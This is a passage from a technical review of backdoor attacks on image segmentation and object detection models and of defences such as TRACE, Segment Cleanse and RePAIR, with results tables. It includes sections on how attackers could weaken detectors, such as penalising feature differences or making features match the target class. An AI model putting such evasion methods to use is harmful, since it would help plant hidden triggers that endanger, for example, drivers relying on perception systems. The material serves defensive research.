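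STRIP and TeCo also do little better than chance on object detectors, whose output is likewise a collection of local predictions. But the adapted versions differ from the originals in ways that could explain part of the failure. According to *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”* (2025), the adapted STRIP blended each input with random noise instead of clean images and averaged the entropy over all the boxes. The adapted TeCo measured the variance of the predicted probabilities over all 75 corrupted copies. That variance can be high just because heavy corruption degrades predictions more than mild corruption does, whereas the original score compares how robust the label is to different types of corruption.

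TRACE does worse when the trigger is natural. One of the seven attacks activates when two ordinary objects appear together, and TRACE's AUC for it on COCO was between 0.75 and 0.82. ConSeg's motorcycle might also be harder for TRACE to handle. TRACE is also slow, since by default it makes 30 predictions for the backgrounds and 50 for the pasted signs.

An attacker who controls training can weaken TRACE further by penalising any difference in B and F between clean and triggered images. For an attack that hides objects, a moderate penalty cut the AUC to 0.58, while the attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* counts this as a failure for the attacker because the success rate was 89 per cent with the weakest penalty. But a car that misses three-quarters of the objects an attacker chooses is still dangerous, and TRACE would rarely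 give a useful warning at that AUC.

### What would change for masks

A segmentation model doesn't output bounding boxes, so TRACE would have to score something else. The obvious choice is a connected region of one predicted class, with the average probability of that class as its confidence. This should work for B2O attacks, which create false cars. In an O2B attack, the car merges with the road around it and leaves no region to score, so only the pasted object could reveal the attack.

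The stop sign is a poor probe for most segmentation backdoors, because a trigger that relabels cars should not change the label of a sign. A defender could paste in a car and check whether the model labels it as road, but would have to repeat this for every class an attacker might want to hide. The test would also fail if the trigger had to be on the object being hidden, as in OFBA. A more general clue is that real cars would reappear in the label map when the pasted object covers the trigger. A whole block of pixels would switch from road to car, perhaps on the other side of the picture. TRACE probably benefits from this clue already, since its AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 on COCO for an attack that hides only one class.

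### Reconstructing the trigger with Segment Cleanse

Segment Cleanse, by contrast, looks for the trigger without any triggered image. *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduced it together with the OFBA attack. It adapts Neural Cleanse, a defence for classifiers. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains that, for each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class. An unusually small change probably indicates a backdoor. The defender then adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model.

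Segment Cleanse reconstructs candidate triggers for objects instead of whole images, and also ends with retraining. It tests and repairs a model but doesn't identify which images are poisoned. Brosch and Maag ran it as a baseline for RePAIR with 1,000 clean images. On DeepLabV3+ it cut the ASR of both IBA variants and OFBA to below 1 per cent, with no loss of mIoU. The ASR of ConSeg stayed at 86.23 per cent, which suggests that the search found no trigger and left the model unchanged. Segment Cleanse also did little on SegFormer, where the ASR of O2B fell only from 87 to 81 per cent. Brosch and Maag retrained only the decoder, the part that turns features into labels, so a backdoor mostly in the encoder could have survived.

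### Disagreement inside the model

RePAIR instead relies on a mismatch within the backdoored model, whose output layer may label a pixel "road" while the features that feed into that layer still resemble those of a car.

A similar idea appeared earlier in object detection. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) described Module Inconsistency Analysis (MIA), which measures how far the scores from these two stages differ. MIA drops the negligible differences and averages the rest. Across four detectors, the average was 0.46 to 0.55 on clean images and 0.61 to 0.72 on triggered ones. MIA uses this average to judge models, not images, and it takes triggered images as input, which a defender wouldn't normally have.

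Brosch and Maag apply the comparison to individual pixels and use it to correct the output. They model a backdoor as a transfer of probability from the victim class v to the target class t:

q = p + ξ(e_t − e_v), with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ p_v

Here p holds the class probabilities the pixel would have without the trigger, q holds its class probabilities with the trigger, and ξ is the amount of probability moved. The vector e_t has a 1 in the target class's position and zeros elsewhere, and e_v is defined the same way for the victim class.

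Suppose a car pixel has probabilities of 0.70 for car, 0.20 for road and 0.10 for building, and the trigger moves an amount ξ from car to road. Road overtakes car once ξ exceeds 0.25, half the gap between them. If ξ is 0.60, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and the label becomes road. Moving 0.60 back would restore the original probabilities exactly. Overtaking the victim class isn't always enough to make the label road, because a third class may have a higher probability than both. For example, a pixel with 0.50 for car, 0.10 for road and 0.40 for building becomes a building pixel if ξ is 0.25.

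RePAIR is not given p or ξ, so it can't directly reverse the transfer. It has to infer which two classes are involved, which pixels the trigger affected and what those pixels should look like.

### Class centroids

For DeepLabV3+, RePAIR takes each pixel's features from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers that merge information at several scales, and normalises them to length 1. The centroid of a class is the average feature vector of all pixels that the model's output assigns to that class, so no human labels are needed. A pixel's internal label is the class whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to its features.

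With only two features, the car centroid might be (0.96, 0.28) and the road centroid (0.28, 0.96). A pixel with features (0.80, 0.60) is closer to car, with a similarity of 0.94, than to road, with 0.80. If the model labels it "road", the two labels disagree. RePAIR never compares an image with centroids calculated from that image, because its mislabelled pixels would contribute to the road centroid.

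SegFormer spreads this information over several layers, so RePAIR measures a pixel's similarity to the victim and target centroids in each selected layer. A logistic regression combines these values to estimate how much the pixel resembles the victim. RePAIR counts the pixel as a hidden victim only if this estimate is higher than 99.5 per cent of the values from the reference images.

### The search over victim-target pairs

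On DeepLabV3+, RePAIR's main evidence for each ordered pair of classes (v, t) is the share of an image's pixels with internal label v and output label t, averaged over a pool of unlabelled images. The 19 Cityscapes classes form 342 such pairs. Ordinary mistakes also add to this share, because the model confuses some classes even without a backdoor.

Suppose a fifth of the pool contains the trigger, and in those images cars that turn into road cover 7 per cent of the pixels. If all those pixels keep their internal car label, the attack adds 1.4 percentage points to the average for car-to-road. If ordinary confusion adds 0.3 points, the total is 1.7. Sidewalk-to-road might reach 1.0 without any attack, so the true pair, car-to-road, has the higher total. If only a twentieth of the pool contains the trigger, the car-to-road total falls to 0.65, which is lower than sidewalk-to-road. The total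 would also be too low, at 0.5, for an attack on a single car covering 1 per cent of the picture, even if a fifth of the pool contained the trigger.

The evidence therefore depends on the pool containing enough triggered images, since a clean pool would contain only ordinary confusion. Brosch and Maag don't report the size of their pools or the share of triggered images in them. RePAIR also uses other cues and stays inactive when no pair is clearly ahead. On SegFormer, it first selects two classes and then decides which is the victim by a vote among several measures.

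They also didn't test the instance-level and conditional attacks that Zhang and colleagues introduced, both of which would leave less evidence. They didn't test several victim classes at once either. OFBA lets an attacker choose the victim through the position of the patch, but they measured its success for only one victim class on each dataset, and RePAIR corrects one pair. An attacker who hid cars in one place and people in another might lose only half of the attack.

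### Screening a contaminated pool

To correct a pixel, RePAIR needs normal examples of the victim class. It takes them from the same pool, which may contain triggered images, so it screens the pool first. It rejects images whose internal labels are unstable. It then rejects those in which the evidence for the victim class has collapsed, and those in which this evidence is moderately weak and an unusual number of victim pixels have the target's label.

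RePAIR never reinstates rejected images, even if few approved images remain. It makes no corrections unless it has at least 24 approved images and coverage of at least 75 per cent of the classes. Brosch and Maag call the approved images "safety-approved" rather than "clean" because they may still contain triggers.

As described, the rules could let some triggered images through. If a trigger changes the output but leaves the features intact, the victim evidence is not weak, so neither of the last two rules applies. This may do little harm to the repair, because the features of those cars still look like car features. But if the screening were used as a poisoned-sample detector, it would miss these images.

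### Finding and repairing the pixels

At run time, RePAIR selects every pixel whose output label is the target class and whose features indicate the victim class. It applies further tests to pixels with weaker internal evidence. One test compares the gap q_t − q_v with the gap expected from similar reference pixels. In the three-class example, the triggered car pixel has a gap of 0.70. If similar reference pixels have a gap of −0.50, the excess is 1.20, and RePAIR selects the pixel.

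It then moves the pixel's features towards those of similar victim pixels in the approved images. When searching for similar pixels, it ignores the direction that separates the victim centroid from the target centroid. Otherwise a triggered car would match the most road-like cars, and the correction would preserve part of the attack. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the corrected features.

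If the pixel is still classified as the target class, RePAIR adjusts the raw output scores of the two classes. Suppose car scores 1.0, road (the target) scores 3.0, and car must lead by 0.5. Car is 2.5 short of that lead, so a full correction splits the difference equally, raising car to 2.25 and lowering road to 1.75. A final check cancels any change that turns an unselected pixel into the target class. RePAIR does not change the model's weights.

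### A bound on the remaining attack success

Brosch and Maag derive a limit on the ASR after repair:

ASR after ≤ ASR before × [m + (1 − m)r] + n

Here m is the share of successfully attacked pixels that RePAIR fails to select, and r is the share of selected ones that keep the target label. The term n is the share of all victim pixels that get the target label only after the repair. If the ASR is 0.95 before the repair, with m = 0.02, r = 0.01 and n = 0, the ASR afterwards is at most 0.028.

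If RePAIR has found the right pair, m can't exceed the share of attacked pixels whose internal victim evidence has disappeared, because RePAIR selects all the others directly. This limit therefore depends on how well the defence's central assumption holds. If the evidence disappeared in half of the attacked pixels, the ASR could reach 0.48 by the same calculation, though the additional tests might detect some of those pixels.

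The bound divides the remaining errors into three groups. Calculating their sizes requires the true labels, so the bound doesn't guarantee any particular result in advance. Brosch and Maag don't report m, r or the share of pixels whose evidence survives, so the support for the assumption is indirect and comes from how far the ASR falls.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives the ASR on Cityscapes in per cent.

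| Attack | DeepLabV3+, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR | SegFormer, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, trigger near the victim | 88.56 | 0.36 | 1.18 | 26.43 | 21.07 | 0.00 |
| IBA, random labels | 97.41 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 28.71 | 22.71 | 0.00 |
| ConSeg | 86.23 | 86.23 | 1.51 | 89.15 | 75.46 | 0.54 |
| OFBA | 60.83 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 45.32 | 36.98 | 0.00 |
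| O2B | 95.49 | 3.31 | 2.35 | 87.39 | 80.67 | 0.00 |
| O2O | 97.03 | 94.20 | 1.00 | 86.24 | 85.30 | 0.00 |
| B2O | 96.87 | 96.85 | 0.46 | 94.11 | 94.11 | 0.00 |
| B2B | 96.82 | 36.95 | 7.86 | 95.46 | 92.91 | 0.31 |

RePAIR is the only defence in the comparison that works against every attack on both models. Segment Cleanse does slightly better on three DeepLabV3+ attacks, and ABL on two, but ABL ruins the model's accuracy. RePAIR's weakest result is against B2B on DeepLabV3+, where about 8 per cent of the attacked pixels keep the wrong label. The distances that Zhang and colleagues measured on DeepLabV3 don't support the possible explanation that sidewalk and road are hard to tell apart from their features, since car and road were about equally close and RePAIR handled the attacks involving them well.

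On clean images, the average mIoU of the DeepLabV3+ models rose from 73.3 to 74.5 per cent with RePAIR, while that of the SegFormer models fell from 75.8 to 72.3 per cent. Models without a backdoor scored 78.7 and 80.5 per cent, respectively.

SegFormer's ASRs of 0.00 and its lower mIoU may have the same cause. Even a clean model labels some pixels along the bottom edge of a car as road, so it would probably score above 0.00 on a car-to-road attack. RePAIR seems to turn borderline road pixels into car pixels as well as undoing the attack. That would lower accuracy on clean images, which have the same borders. Separate scores for car and road would test this, but Brosch and Maag report only averages over all classes. They also don't report how many victim pixels get their correct label back, which the ASR doesn't measure.

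On PASCAL VOC, where the attacks relabelled people as background, 5.4 to 19.7 per cent of the victim pixels still had the wrong label on DeepLabV3+ after repair. On SegFormer the figure was at most 0.5 per cent. Background is a difficult target because it covers everything from sky to furniture, so its centroid doesn't describe any one kind of thing. Three of the five DeepLabV3+ attacks were weak even before repair, with ASRs of 12 to 16 per cent, so some of the remaining wrong labels may be ordinary errors. Brosch and Maag don't give the mIoU of the undefended VOC models, so the repair's effect on mIoU there is unknown.

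RePAIR was not run on ADE20K because the attack success rate without a defence was between 2.4 and 4.9 per cent, so there was almost no backdoor to remove.

### From suspicious pixels to suspicious images

RePAIR locates and repairs pixels but does not classify incoming images as triggered or clean. Its closest step to detecting poisoned samples is the screening of the pool, which accepts or rejects whole images. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many triggered or clean images the screening rejected. They also give no recall, false positive rate or AUC to compare with those of STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix.

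A low ASR doesn't show how accurate the screening step is. The repair could work well even if screening let a few triggered images into the references or threw out half of the clean images, as long as enough good examples remained.

The selected pixels could still provide a detection score, but flagging every image with at least one selected pixel wouldn't work, because RePAIR allows some false selections. One of its tests allows up to 5 per cent of reference pixels to exceed the limit. If that rate applied to a whole 512 × 1024 image, about 26,000 clean pixels would exceed it, far more than a distant pedestrian covers. Counting selected pixels over the image would then dilute the signal as averaging does.

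The arrangement of the pixels may be more useful than their number. False selections should lie mostly along boundaries, while a hidden car would form a solid block. A detector could score each image by the size of the largest connected region where the features and the output indicate different classes. To filter training data, someone could instead compare the features with the mask and look for blocks that are labeled road but have the features of a car. Brosch and Maag have published their code and had triggered and clean versions of their test images, so measuring the AUC of such a score would take little extra work.

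### Attacks that also change the features

RePAIR relies on the victim's features surviving the attack, and an attacker who knows this could try to change them too. Brosch and Maag tested no such attack. All eight attacks they tested come from earlier papers, and the designers of those attacks had no reason to evade a comparison of features and output. If triggered cars had the same internal features as road, the direct comparison would find nothing, and the bound would allow the ASR to stay the same.

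BadVSFM, the attack on video segmentation, shows that an attacker who controls training can move features in this way, though the model becomes somewhat less accurate on clean videos. In classifiers, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes an attack called Adaptive-patch that makes the features of clean and triggered images similar. HTell, the paper's own method for judging whole models, still identified 87 of 88 models backdoored with Adaptive-patch or another advanced attack, and wrongly flagged three of 88 clean models.

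The closest test of an attack that affects both sides of such a comparison comes from object detection. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran MIA on Faster R-CNN models with a backdoor called SPONGE, which floods the output with false objects. MIA's AUC was 0.00 on both datasets. They explain that the attack corrupts both the part of the model that locates objects and the part that classifies them, which removes the disagreement MIA detects.

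An AUC of zero, however, means that every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one, so the two stages agreed unusually well in the backdoored models. If the disagreement had merely returned to normal, the AUC would have been near 0.5. A detector that treated both high and low disagreement as suspicious would have separated the models perfectly in this test. Such a detector might also catch a segmentation attack that forces features and output to agree, if the attack made triggered pixels look more like the road centroid than real road does. A careful attacker could avoid this by matching the normal spread of road features as well as their average.

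It is less clear what an attacker could do by poisoning data alone. Such an attacker chooses the images and masks but not the loss function, so any change to the features must come from ordinary training. The Cityscapes results suggest that known attacks of this kind leave enough evidence in the features for RePAIR to use, at least in two architectures at a 10 per cent poisoning rate.
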